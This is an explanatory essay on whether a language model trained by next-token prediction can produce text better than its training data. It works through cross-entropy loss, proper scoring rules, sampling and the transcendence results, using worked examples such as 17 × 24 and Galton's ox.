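# Whether a next-token predictor trained on average text can produce output better than its training data

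## The claim that a text predictor cannot beat its training text

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a huge amount of writing, much of it from the internet, by adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts that writing well. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini started out this way. Many people conclude that such a program can never write better than the text it learned from. This seems plausible because a copy is rarely better than its original. Whether it is true depends on how the program turns its predictions into text and on what "better" means.

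### From predictions to text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Given some text, the model assigns every token on a fixed list a probability of coming next. After "The capital of Switzerland is", it might give 90 percent to "Bern", 3 percent to "Zurich" and 1 percent to "a", and divide the rest among tens of thousands of other tokens. This set of probabilities, called the predicted distribution, is the model's only output at each step. Much simpler software then picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. This process repeats for every token in the answer.

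During training, the model makes the same predictions on text that people have already written. For each token in the collection, the training software compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable next time. Nobody grades the text for truth or style during this process, so each token of a careful proof counts as much as each token of a careless forum post.

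A model with only this training is a base model. Given a question, it may answer or may add more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. To make the assistants that most people use, companies train the base model further to imitate example answers written by paid people. They also apply reinforcement learning, which pushes the model toward outputs that score well by some measure. The economist Tom Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, considers training on the paid examples to be imitation too, but of a narrower group of people. That group need not be ordinary. Pike, in *LLMs Aren’t Just “Trained On the Internet” Anymore*, imagines a company buying 50,000 samples of PhDs expressing thoughtful uncertainty about questions they cannot answer, a kind of writing that is rare on the internet.

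People often make this claim about base models but illustrate it with assistants, usually by pointing to ChatGPT's blandness. In a comment quoted by a reader in the Tildes forum thread *Why AI isn't going to make art*, the essayist Gwern says that base models are often wacky and bizarre, and that the blandness comes from later training, which restricts a model that can mimic every style to a narrow range. If Gwern is right, a dull paragraph from an assistant is poor evidence about what text prediction can do.

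### The argument, premise by premise

In its simplest form the ceiling argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers train the model to imitate human text.
2. Most human text is ordinary.
3. So the model's output is ordinary at best.

The first premise describes a base model accurately but an assistant only partly. The second is hard to dispute for text from the open internet, though easier to dispute for commissioned writing. The conclusion also requires assuming that a good imitation of a huge and varied body of text will only match that text's average quality. People rarely state this assumption, and most of the disagreement is about it.

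A more careful version of the claim drops the second premise and allows that a model might write as well as the best person in its data, but no better. A LessWrong contributor reconstructs this version in *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* The argument is that people typed the text, so a model could predict it perfectly by modeling those people, which takes no more ability than they had. Nobody knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, so it appears nowhere in the text, and training gives a model no reason to work it out. The same goes for proofs too hard for any mathematician. This argument is better than the first because it accounts for the best writers in the data as well as the ordinary ones. In 2026, *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, in the newsletter AGI Friday, described it as still common and then disputed it.

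Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) begin *Transcendence* by observing that a model trained only to imitate human data might not be expected to outperform the humans at what they were trying to do. The researchers then look for cases where it does.

### Three things "average" can mean

The word "average" does a lot of work in the simple version, and it has at least three meanings there.

"Average" can mean a blend of many texts. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024) reasons this way in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*. He estimates that a ten-thousand-word story takes roughly ten thousand choices, and a hundred-word prompt supplies about a hundred. The program has to fill in the rest. It can mimic one particular writer, which Chiang says gives derivative work, or take "an average of the choices that other writers have made", which he equates with the least interesting choices possible.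 Gwern replies that text mostly has no such average. There is no letter halfway between "a" and "b", so the program has to pick one.

"Average text" can also mean typical text, the kind most people would write. In *The banality of ChatGPT*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, Erik Hoel tried an early ChatGPT and judged its sonnet to be about the median of what a class of first-year college students would hand in.

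It can also mean average quality, which is the mean score the texts would get if each one were graded. Hoel's remark could be read this way too, so the meanings are easy to confuse.

"Average" can mean the typical answer, the average quality of the answers, or a blend of them, and these can differ. Suppose that most people who write down the capital of Switzerland put Bern and some put Zurich. The typical answer is Bern, which is correct. The average quality is lower, because some of the answers are wrong. A blend of Bern and Zurich is not an answer at all. If most people had put Zurich, the typical answer would be wrong, and so worse than the average quality. So "the model produces the average" could mean that the model produces nonsense, a correct answer or something of middling quality, depending on which average the speaker has in mind.

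### Better than whom?

"Better" also needs a careful definition. Cunningham sets out four possible standards for calling a model superhuman: weak, medium, strong and super-strong. All four measure error as the squared difference between an answer and the truth, averaged over a set of questions.

For example, two farmers at a livestock fair might guess the weights of a 1,200-pound ox and a 300-pound pig. The cattle farmer guesses 1,210 for the ox and 270 for the pig. He is off by 10 and 30, so his squared errors are 100 and 900, with an average of 500. The pig farmer guesses 1,150 and 310. He is off by 50 and 10, for an average squared error of 1,300. The means of their guesses are 1,180 and 290, which are off by 20 and 10, for an average squared error of 250.

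| Standard | The model's error must be no larger than | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | the average of the people's own errors | 900 |
| Medium | the error of the people's averaged answer | 250 |
| Strong | the error of the best single person | 500 |
| Super-strong | the error of whoever comes closest on each question | 100 |

To meet the weak standard, a model only has to do as well as a randomly chosen person does on average. To meet the medium standard, it has to match the crowd's pooled guess, which can be very accurate. At a fair in 1906, the statistician Francis Galton collected 787 guesses at the weight of an ox. According to the LessWrong post *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, the middle guess was 1,207 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. The strong standard is the one used for chess by Zhang and colleagues, who say a model shows transcendence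 when it plays better than every player whose games it learned from. To meet the super-strong standard, a model has to match the right specialist on every question, such as the cattle farmer on oxen and the pig farmer on pigs.

In the table, the medium standard is harder to meet than the strong one, 250 against 500, but only because of the numbers chosen. If the errors stay the same size but both farmers guess too high each time, their guesses are 1,210 and 1,250 for the ox, and 330 and 310 for the pig. The best single person still scores 500, but the pooled guesses are now 1,230 and 320, off by 30 and 20, and their error rises to 650. The strong standard is now harder, which is why Cunningham says that nobody can rank the two in general.

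The switch happens because the average of the people's squared errors always equals the squared error of their pooled answer plus the spread of their answers around it. The average is 900 in both versions, but the pooled answer's squared error is 250 in the first and 650 in the second, and the spread makes up the rest. Pooling removes the spread and leaves the people's shared error, so it helps a great deal when they disagree in different directions and much less when they all lean the same way. Since the spread is never negative, pooling can never do worse than the weak standard.

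The super-strong standard is always at least as demanding as the strong one, because taking the closest guess on each question does at least as well as taking any one person's guesses throughout. But it can be less demanding than the medium one. If one person guesses ten pounds high and another ten pounds low, their pooled guess is exactly right and beats them both. In a crowd of 787 this hardly matters, because someone will almost always be closer than the pooled guess, if only by luck. This role for luck makes the standard slightly odd, since the winner is chosen after the answers are known.

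One experiment can support opposite headlines, depending on the standard used to judge its results. The Debrief's *AI Can Match Average Human Creativity* covers a study that used the Divergent Association Task, in which participants list words as unrelated to each other as possible. Models of the GPT-4 generation did about as well as the average person, but people in the top half of the scores, and especially the top tenth, beat every model in the study. Those models are old now, so the finding is a poor guide to what current ones can do.

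On some questions, a model cannot meet the super-strong standard by definition. Cunningham's example is reading comprehension, where a sentence means roughly what people take it to mean. Content moderation is similar when the "right" decision is whatever most paid reviewers chose, or whatever a senior employee decides on reflection. If a human answer defines the truth, then some human has zero error on that question, and a model can only tie with that person. The model can still beat the average reviewer by being more consistent, or beat amateurs where experts set the answer key. This limit comes from the measurement and applies to any machine, but it doesn't apply to everything that people judge. Readers can prefer a model's summary to one that a person wrote, because their preference sets the standard, not the human-written summary.

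### Who makes the argument, and who answers it

Chiang's essay is probably the best-known statement of the "blend" version. In November 2024, Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, applied a version to assistants, saying that asking an AI something is closer to "asking the average data labeler". Companies pay these labelers to write and rate example answers. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher explains what "Ask the AI" really means* gives the example of a question about the top ten sights in Amsterdam, where the answer follows what labelers wrote for similar questions. A year later David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, gave the argument a mathematical form. The University of South Australia (2025) announced that Cropley had found a built-in ceiling on the creativity of language models, which would keep them from ever rivaling the most creative people. Live Science's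 *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?* places the ceiling between amateur and professional. A model below that ceiling could still easily meet Cunningham's weak standard.

Samuel Bowman argued against the claim in a section of a paper, on the grounds that models see far more text than any person and that reinforcement learning can reward helpful answers nobody has demonstrated. Cunningham, who found little else written on the question in 2023, adds a formal model with five ways that imitation could beat the people it imitates. In *Ilya Sutskever*, Dwarkesh Patel put the claim to Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Sutskever granted that on the surface imitation seems only to copy people, but thought a good enough predictor could extrapolate to a person wiser than anyone in its data. When Patel asked where that insight would come from, Sutskever said it would come from the data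 of regular people, since predicting their words well means understanding what produced them.

Several writers reply that text records more than its authors understood. The LessWrong post on GPT-N gives the example of games between chess engines, which people put online without being able to play at that level. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the general argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the website for Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, illustrates it with the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who wrote down the positions of Mars without ever finding the law behind them. A program would predict Brahe's journal better if it found the law. Yudkowsky and Soares are arguing about what is possible in principle. In early 2025 they thought that actual models were "not quite there yet", and they later added a note that some had begun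 to do new mathematics.

The post about Galton's ox relies on a different idea, that a model can average away the random errors of individual writers. One commenter objects that this works only if people's errors are mostly noise, and asks why shared bias couldn't account for most of the error. The example of the two farmers shows the same dependence. Zhang and colleagues tested the noise idea on chess, and *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds two other ways a model can beat its training text, through specialized sources and through generalization.

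Two other writers dispute the first premise. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, Kelsey Piper calls the claim that all AIs do is predict the next word "highbrow misinformation". Some of Piper's readers answered that the later training is only a layer on top of a prediction machine. Scott Alexander responds to them in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He argues that training selected for prediction, but that this doesn't settle what kind of computation the trained model performs. Similarly, evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but people still do arithmetic by carrying the one.

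## What cross-entropy loss rewards

Developers train a base model by lowering its cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the model predicts what people wrote. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs, including errors. A model that instead predicted what the writers should have written would have a higher loss.

### One token, then a whole text

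For a single token, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, 1/4 gives 2 bits, 1/8 gives 3 bits, and a probability of 1 gives zero. Many papers use natural logarithms and report the loss in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. The probabilities of the other tokens affect the loss only indirectly, because all the probabilities must add up to 1.

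The chain rule of probability extends this to a whole text. The probability of a text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, it gives the sequence a probability of 1/64. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the loss for the three tokens is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits, which equals −log₂(1/64). Lowering the average loss per token therefore makes the whole collection of text more probable under the model. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. During training, the model predicts each token from the text people actually wrote up to that point, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes.

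*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) treats the loss as a file size. A standard method called arithmetic coding can use a model's probabilities to compress any text to at most 2 bits more than the model's loss on that text. Decompression has to restore the original exactly, including every typo and wrong sum.

### The cost of knowing that 17 × 24 is 408

Suppose the training text contains the question "What is 17 × 24?" many times, with answers from many writers. The correct answer, 408, makes up 40 percent of these answers, while 398 makes up 25 percent, 418 makes up 20 percent and 428 makes up 15 percent. For simplicity, treat each answer as one token.

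A faithful predictor gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the text. A confident predictor gives 97 percent to 408 and 1 percent to each wrong answer. The table shows each predictor's loss, in bits, when each answer appears.

| Answer in the text | Share | Faithful predictor's loss | Confident predictor's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 (correct) | 40% | 1.32 | 0.04 |
| 398 | 25% | 2.00 | 6.64 |
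| 418 | 20% | 2.32 | 6.64 |
| 428 | 15% | 2.74 | 6.64 |
| Average, weighted by share | | 1.90 | 4.00 |

The confident predictor is much better at answering the sums, but its average loss is more than twice the faithful predictor's. Its loss is 1.28 bits lower wherever a writer got the sum right, but it is 6.64 bits for each of the 60 percent of writers who got it wrong. A predictor that gave 25 percent to each of the four answers would have a lower average loss, 2.00 bits. A compressed file of 1,000 such answers would take about 1,900 bits with the faithful predictor and about 4,000 with the confident one, because the file has to record which 600 answers were wrong and what they were.

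The loss does not depend on 408 being correct. If 398 and 408 swapped frequencies, the faithful predictor would put 40 percent on 398 and its loss would still be 1.90 bits.

However, a predictor slightly more accurate than the writers would have only slightly higher loss. If it raised the probability of 408 to 50 percent and reduced the probabilities of the wrong answers in proportion, its loss would be 1.93 bits. The penalty becomes severe only when a model assigns almost no probability to answers that people often give.

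Predicting text and writing it well are different skills. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) compared people with models at prediction in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*. Sixty participants made 18,530 guesses at the next token in passages from the web and were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for GPT-3. GPT-Neo-125M, a model about a thousandth the size of GPT-3, also beat every participant, although people write far more coherently than models that small. The gap was considerably smaller on tokens that were whole words, but the researchers could not tell whether unfamiliar tokens had held people back or whether leaving those tokens out had skewed the comparison. They attribute the models' lead partly to the fact that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a model has to assign probabilities to all the plausible ones.

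Perplexity is another way to express the loss: 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. The faithful predictor's perplexity is about 3.7, so it is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 3.7 answers. The confident predictor's perplexity is about 16, even though the text contains only four answers.

### Why the minimum is the data's own distribution

The faithful predictor beats every other predictor on this loss, and a short derivation shows why. Write p(x) for the share of answer x in the data and q(x) for the probability that the model gives it. The expected loss is each answer's penalty weighted by its share:

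Expected loss = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

The logarithm of q(x) equals log p(x) minus log [p(x)/q(x)]. Putting that into the formula splits the loss in two:

Expected loss = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

The sum −Σ p(x) log p(x) is the entropy of the data. It measures how varied the writers' answers are and doesn't depend on the model. The sum Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)] is the KL divergence from data to model, the extra loss in bits when the model's probabilities differ from the data's. For 17 × 24, the entropy is 1.90 bits. The faithful predictor's KL divergence is zero, and the confident predictor's is 2.10 bits, which brings the confident predictor's loss to 4.00 bits.

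It remains to show that the KL divergence can never be negative. For any positive number t, the natural logarithm of t is at most t − 1, and the two are equal only when t is 1. Set t to q(x)/p(x), multiply both sides by p(x) and add up over all the answers that occur:

Σ p(x) ln [q(x)/p(x)] ≤ Σ q(x) − Σ p(x) ≤ 0

The final step holds because the shares p(x) add up to 1 and the model's probabilities for those answers add up to at most 1. The left side is the negative of the KL divergence, in nats, so the KL divergence is zero or more. It is zero only if q(x) equals p(x) for every answer, so the data's own distribution is the only one that minimizes the loss. Swapping p and q gives a different quantity, which becomes important in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

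In real text, p differs for every context, and the loss averages over all of them. The ideal model matches the data's conditional distribution, which is the share of each next token given everything before it. Zhang and colleagues note that when several writers contribute equally to the same contexts, that distribution is the average of the writers' individual distributions. The loss is the same whether 40 percent of people always get 17 × 24 right or everyone gets it right 40 percent of the time.

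A model can be calibrated and still have a high loss. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) gives the example of a model that ignores the context and always predicts each token's overall frequency. This model is calibrated, because tokens to which it gives 5 percent turn up 5 percent of the time, but its loss is high because it uses none of the information in the context. In the paper's tests on 45 versions of real models, correcting the calibration lowered the loss by less than 0.34 percent. Those models were already close to calibrated, and most of their avoidable loss came from information they had failed to extract from the context.

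### Proper scoring rules and the price of near-zero probability

A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known. The rule is strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probabilities they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to weather forecasting, where Brier looked in 1950 for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. Log loss is strictly proper because the KL divergence is zero only when the forecast matches the true distribution.

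Some sensible-looking rules fail this test, such as rewarding a model with the probability it gave to the actual answer, without taking a logarithm. On 17 × 24, the faithful predictor would average 0.285, the confident one 0.394, and one that put all its probability on 408 would average 0.40. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) show in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that this linear score is improper in general, because it encourages forecasters to exaggerate the likeliest outcomes. Taking the logarithm removes this incentive.

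Other strictly proper rules, such as the Brier score, also have their minimum at the true shares. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcome, counting the answer that occurred as 1 and all the others as 0. But the log score is the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability of what happened. This makes it practical for long texts, as Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*. With a list of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible thousand-token texts has about 4,700 digits, too many for any computer to add up a score over. Shao and colleagues therefore apply the other rules to one token at a time.

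All strictly proper scoring rules rank the perfect model first, but they can rank imperfect ones differently. Suppose a predictor gives 45 percent to 408, 30 percent to 398, 25 percent to 418 and nothing to 428. Its Brier score is slightly better than that of the predictor that gives 25 percent to everything, 0.745 against 0.750, where lower is better. Its log loss is infinite, because 428 does occur and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Giving a near-zero probability to an answer that occurs adds a finite but large loss. If the confident predictor cut the probability of each wrong answer from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, its loss would rise from 4.00 to 7.97 bits.

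A model trained on log loss therefore has to give some probability to everything that people write, including things that a careful writer would leave out. In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) checked 300 headlines by hand from a collection of news articles paired with headlines. They found that 35 percent contained facts missing from the article, such as the word "Thursday" where the text gave no day. These headlines had an average loss of 34.3, against 20.5 for headlines that the article supported. A model can lower that loss only by giving some probability to unsupported details, and it then produces such details for other articles too. Kang and Hashimoto changed the training to skip the examples with the highest loss. Raters judged the resulting headlines more factual than those from standard methods, and as factual as the human ones.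 Dropping some of the data reduced the number of invented details, which is good evidence that some of them came from fitting that data.

It is less clear whether a different proper rule would train better models. Shao and colleagues found that switching to the Brier score or a related rule could substantially improve translation and summarization, including in language models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. But *On Sampling-Based Training Criteria for Neural Language Modeling* (2021) reports that models trained on squared errors in their probabilities were much worse than models trained on cross-entropy, despite a great deal of tuning. It measured them by perplexity, though, which is cross-entropy in another form and so favors models trained on cross-entropy.

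### Losses that ask for a single answer

Squared error behaves quite differently when it applies to the answers themselves instead of their probabilities. Suppose a model had to give one number for 17 × 24 and paid the squared distance to whatever the writer put. Its best choice would be the mean of the writers' answers:

0.40 × 408 + 0.25 × 398 + 0.20 × 418 + 0.15 × 428 = 410.5

The mean of the written answers, 410.5, is wrong, and nobody wrote it. But its average squared error against those answers is 98.75, lower than the 105 for the correct answer, 408. A mean is a sensible guess for the weight of an ox, where being close is useful, but not for a multiplication problem, where a close answer is still wrong.

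*Latent Reasoning via Sentence Embedding Prediction* (2025) describes a model that predicts the next sentence as a list of numbers representing its meaning. Several quite different sentences may fit the same context, and training with squared error tends to blend them into one averaged representation. The paper instead uses cross-entropy on the words of the sentence. Cross-entropy keeps the alternatives separate, each with its own probability, so Chiang's picture of a program that averages other writers' choices would better suit a model trained on squared error.

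Zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong guess, however close, and 0 for a right one, so the best single guess is the most common answer. A guess of 408 differs from the writer's answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for 398. Here the most common answer is also correct, but only because the writers' mistakes are spread over three different numbers. If 45 percent of the writers had made the same mistake, the best guess under zero-one loss would have been that wrong answer.

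Gneiting and Raftery classify zero-one loss as a proper but not strictly proper score for probabilities. It depends only on whether the top-ranked answer occurred. The faithful and confident predictors both rank 408 first, so both match 40 percent of the writers and get the same score. Zero-one loss is also awkward to train on, because a small change in the probabilities usually leaves the top answer unchanged and gives the training software no direction to follow. Log loss avoids this problem because it changes smoothly with every probability. A user can still take the most common answer from a model trained on log loss, which is how greedy decoding works.

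### What the ideal leaves out

The derivation assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution. Real training has neither.

With limited data, the proportions of answers in the training text differ from those in the writing it samples. If the text contained only 20 answers to 17 × 24, there would be about a 4 percent chance that none of them was 428. The sample might then contain nine answers of 408, six of 398 and five of 418. A model that matched this sample perfectly would give 428 zero probability, and its loss would become infinite the first time that mistake appeared in new text. Developers therefore measure loss on text kept out of training.

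In long texts this problem affects almost every token. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) considers a model predicting the 4,096th token of a document. So many openings of 4,095 tokens are possible that a given one will rarely occur twice, even in trillions of tokens. If it occurs once, only one token follows it, so the training text's conditional distribution gives that token a probability of 100 percent. The paper argues that the entropy of any finite collection falls toward zero as the context grows. A model that matched the collection perfectly would have memorized it. To predict new text, a model has to apply patterns from similar openings.

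A model's limited size adds further error. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) describes a widely used formula, published by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, that estimates the loss as the sum of three parts. One part shrinks as the model grows, another shrinks as the data grows, and the third represents the entropy of the text and stays constant however much either grows. Doubling the number of parameters removes about a fifth of the part that depends on model size.

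Nobody can measure that constant directly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted it on web text from August 2026 and got about 0.46 bits per byte, with a plausible range of 0.38 to 0.48. A byte is roughly one English letter. The estimate also depends on the formula. When *Scaling Laws for Code* fitted a different formula to program code, the constant came out close to zero. Cross-entropy is exactly the sum of entropy and KL divergence, but researchers know only the total and have to estimate how much of it a better model could remove.

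A model that is too limited to match the data can also do worse than its loss suggests. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that if some setting of the model would match the data exactly, training on more texts brings the model's distribution steadily closer to the writers', and this guarantee does not weaken for longer texts. The average quality of the model's output, by any measure, then comes close to the writers' average. If no setting matches exactly, log loss can select a model whose error grows with the length of the text, even when a much better setting is available. These are worst cases built for a proof, but they show that imitation by a limited model can fall below the average of its sources.

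A model can also reach the minimum loss regardless of what it outputs for contexts that never occur, because those contexts contribute nothing to the expected loss. Waghmare and Ziegel's version of the theorem therefore requires a match only for inputs that have some chance of appearing.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, demonstrated this with a tiny artificial language. Every training text was a run of the letter a followed by an equally long run of b, such as aaabbb. They gave the model openings like "abaa", which break the pattern because an a comes after a b, and checked whether it still finished with equal numbers of each letter. It did 43.7 percent of the time. Two other models had extra training on such openings, one with helpful examples and one with misleading ones. All three reached the same minimal loss on ordinary texts, but their success rates on the pattern-breaking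 openings differed widely. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7 percent to inductive bias, the tendency of a model's design and training method to favor some patterns over others when the data permits several.

Cross-entropy loss constrains a model's predictions in rare contexts almost as little as in impossible ones. If 17 × 24 came up once in every billion tokens, a model could match the training distribution everywhere else but answer this one question confidently, and its average loss would rise by only about two billionths of a bit per token. Reizinger and colleagues prove a related result about learning a task from examples in the prompt. Given a model with this ability, they can construct another that lacks it and whose KL divergence from the first is arbitrarily small. A low average loss is therefore weak evidence about how a model will answer any particular rare question,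 and its answer could be better or worse than the writers'.

In the chess experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a game has usually reached a position that no training game contains by about move 15, with most of the game still to play. The model then has no recorded move frequencies to match, so it has to choose its moves by generalizing from other games. Their theory, however, assumes that every position has some chance of appearing in the data.

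## Why sampling from the predicted distribution is not averaging

For 17 × 24, the faithful predictor assigns a probability of 40 percent to 408, 25 percent to 398, 20 percent to 418 and 15 percent to 428. The software picks one of these at random according to their probabilities, so it returns an answer that people wrote rather than an average of them.

### Predict, draw, append, repeat

The software draws an answer by laying the four probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picking a random point. A point below 0.40 gives 408, a point between 0.40 and 0.65 gives 398, and so on. No point gives 410.5, the mean of the written answers, because no part of the line is assigned to that number. In 1,000 draws, 408 would come up about 400 times. This is sampling at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The next section covers lower temperatures, which sharpen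 them.

For a longer answer, the software adds the drawn token to the text and the model predicts again. By the chain rule, this process produces each complete text with exactly the probability the model assigns to it, so working one token at a time loses nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) points out that human speakers also produce one word at a time.

Appending each sampled token to the input also keeps a text consistent. Suppose half the versions of a story end with "The captain drowned, and the village held a funeral", and the other half with "The captain returned, and the village held a feast". After "The captain", a faithful model gives 50 percent each to "drowned" and "returned". If "drowned" is drawn, it is part of the input when the model reaches "held a", and every training story in which the captain drowned continues with "funeral". If the software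 drew both words without feeding the first one back, half the stories would pair a drowning with a feast or a return with a funeral. Mixing the two distributions halves the probability of each ending, but it doesn't blend their contents.

*Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, the post about Galton's ox, begins with the related misconception that language models try to write the least surprising text possible. Sampling at temperature 1 does not do this. Measured by log loss, the faithful model's draws for 17 × 24 average 1.90 bits of surprise, the same as the human answers, while a program that always wrote 408 would average 1.32 bits. The difference is much larger in long texts. If the most likely token had a probability of 90 percent at every step, a 500-token answer would contain about 50 less likely tokens on average, and only about one answer in 10²³ would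 contain none.

The post treats the difference between the most likely word and the word a person wrote as noise. One commenter replied that it might sometimes be noise and sometimes creativity. A model sampled at temperature 1 reproduces both kinds of difference.

### The average sample scores the writers' average

The ceiling argument is partly right. Suppose half the answers to 17 × 24 come from a careful writer, who is right 60 percent of the time, and half from a careless writer, who is right 20 percent of the time. Overall, 40 percent of the answers are right. A model that samples from this mixture is also right 40 percent of the time, which is better than the careless writer but worse than the careful one.

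Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of writers and any way of scoring single outputs. Write fᵢ(y|x) for the probability that writer i gives output y to input x, r(x, y) for the score of that output, and w(x) for how often input x comes up in the test. A writer's average score is then

R(fᵢ) = Σ w(x) Σ fᵢ(y|x) r(x, y)

where the sums run over all inputs x and all outputs y. With k writers in equal shares, the distribution of the training text is

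f̄(y|x) = (1/k) [f₁(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)]

Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model matches this mixture, so the model's average score is R(f̄). The score formula only multiplies the probabilities by fixed numbers and adds up the results. Putting the mixture into it therefore gives the average of the writers' scores:

R(f̄) = (1/k) [R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ)] ≤ the largest R(fᵢ)

An average cannot be larger than its largest member, so the model cannot beat the best writer, and it can tie only if all the writers have the same average score. This is the paper's Proposition 1, which rules out transcendence under the stated conditions.

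The output y can be a single token or a whole novel, and r can measure truth, style or any other property of a single output. It does not cover properties of a whole batch of outputs, such as variety. A hundred stories drawn from a mixture of writers could easily have more varied plots than a hundred stories by any one of them.

The proof assumes that every writer is equally likely to have answered every input. Unequal shares would not matter much if they were the same for every input. If the careful writer had produced three quarters of the text on every question, the model would be right 50 percent of the time, still below the careful writer's 60 percent. The result can fail if the shares change with the input, as the section on context explains. The proof also assumes sampling at temperature 1 and the ideal fit from the previous section, which real training only approximates.

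Zhang and colleagues trained separate chess models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. At temperature 1, no model exceeded the rating limit of its training games, as the proposition predicts. This result is encouraging but not a strict test of the proposition, because most positions after the opening never appeared in the training games.

The proposition is about an average over many samples. A single answer to 17 × 24 is either right or wrong, not 40 percent right. If a hundred novelists contributed equally and the model imitated them perfectly, about one sample in a hundred would be as good as the best novelist's work and about one in a hundred as bad as the worst. The claim that the model's output is average is therefore true of the mean score but false of most individual texts. Anyone who can tell good samples from bad ones can use this variation, as a later section shows.

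### How a poor fit lowers quality

A model that fits its training text imperfectly can do worse than the average writer, and even worse than the worst one. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with the trigram model, a type common in the 1980s that predicts each word from only the two words before it. Suppose the training text contains two error-free sentences in equal numbers, "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind". The model predicts "her" or "his" from only the words "out of", so the probability of each word must be the same in both sentences. It therefore gets half of the endings wrong, whatever those probabilities are.

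Current models read much more context, but they can still miss details in it. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time. A model may read that word as the tokens "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which hides the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

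### Errors that lead to more errors

During generation, unlike in training, a model predicts from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. The usual worry is that small errors compound over many steps. If each step of a task succeeds with probability p and a single error ruins the result, the chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. At 99 percent per step, a model has a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps.

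*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) inverts this calculation to find the number of steps at which the success rate falls to one half. That number is ln(0.5)/ln(p), which is about 69 for a model that is 99 percent reliable per step and about 693 for one that is 99.9 percent reliable. So a small improvement per step can make much longer tasks possible. The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that the model never corrects itself, and both assumptions are doubtful.

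Older experiments disagreed about how errors grow. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found that models got somewhat worse when generating from their own text, but the damage did not increase with length because the models tended to recover. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that errors grew faster than in proportion to length. It also found that perplexity doesn't capture this growth. Perplexity is normally measured on human text, so it doesn't show how a model handles its own mistakes.

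Sinha and colleagues tested newer models on a deliberately simple task. They gave each model a list that paired common words with numbers. At each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without an error. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors a history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Accuracy also fell somewhat with an error-free history, so length alone caused some of the decline. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but seeing errors affected them no less.

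The difficulty of each step matters too. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models kept an accurate count when each turn only required adding one.

Sinha and colleagues suspect that errors lead to more errors because models learn to predict what usually follows a given text, and text with mistakes in it usually contains more of them. But this need not lower a model's average quality. Suppose the careful and careless writers from the earlier example each fill in a long list of similar sums. After one wrong answer, the odds are two to one that the writer is the careless one, so a faithful model's chance of getting the next sum right falls from 40 to 33 percent. After a right answer, it rises to 50 percent. The first answer is wrong 60 percent of the time and right 40 percent, so the second is still right 40 percent of the time on average, although the mistakes are more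 clustered.

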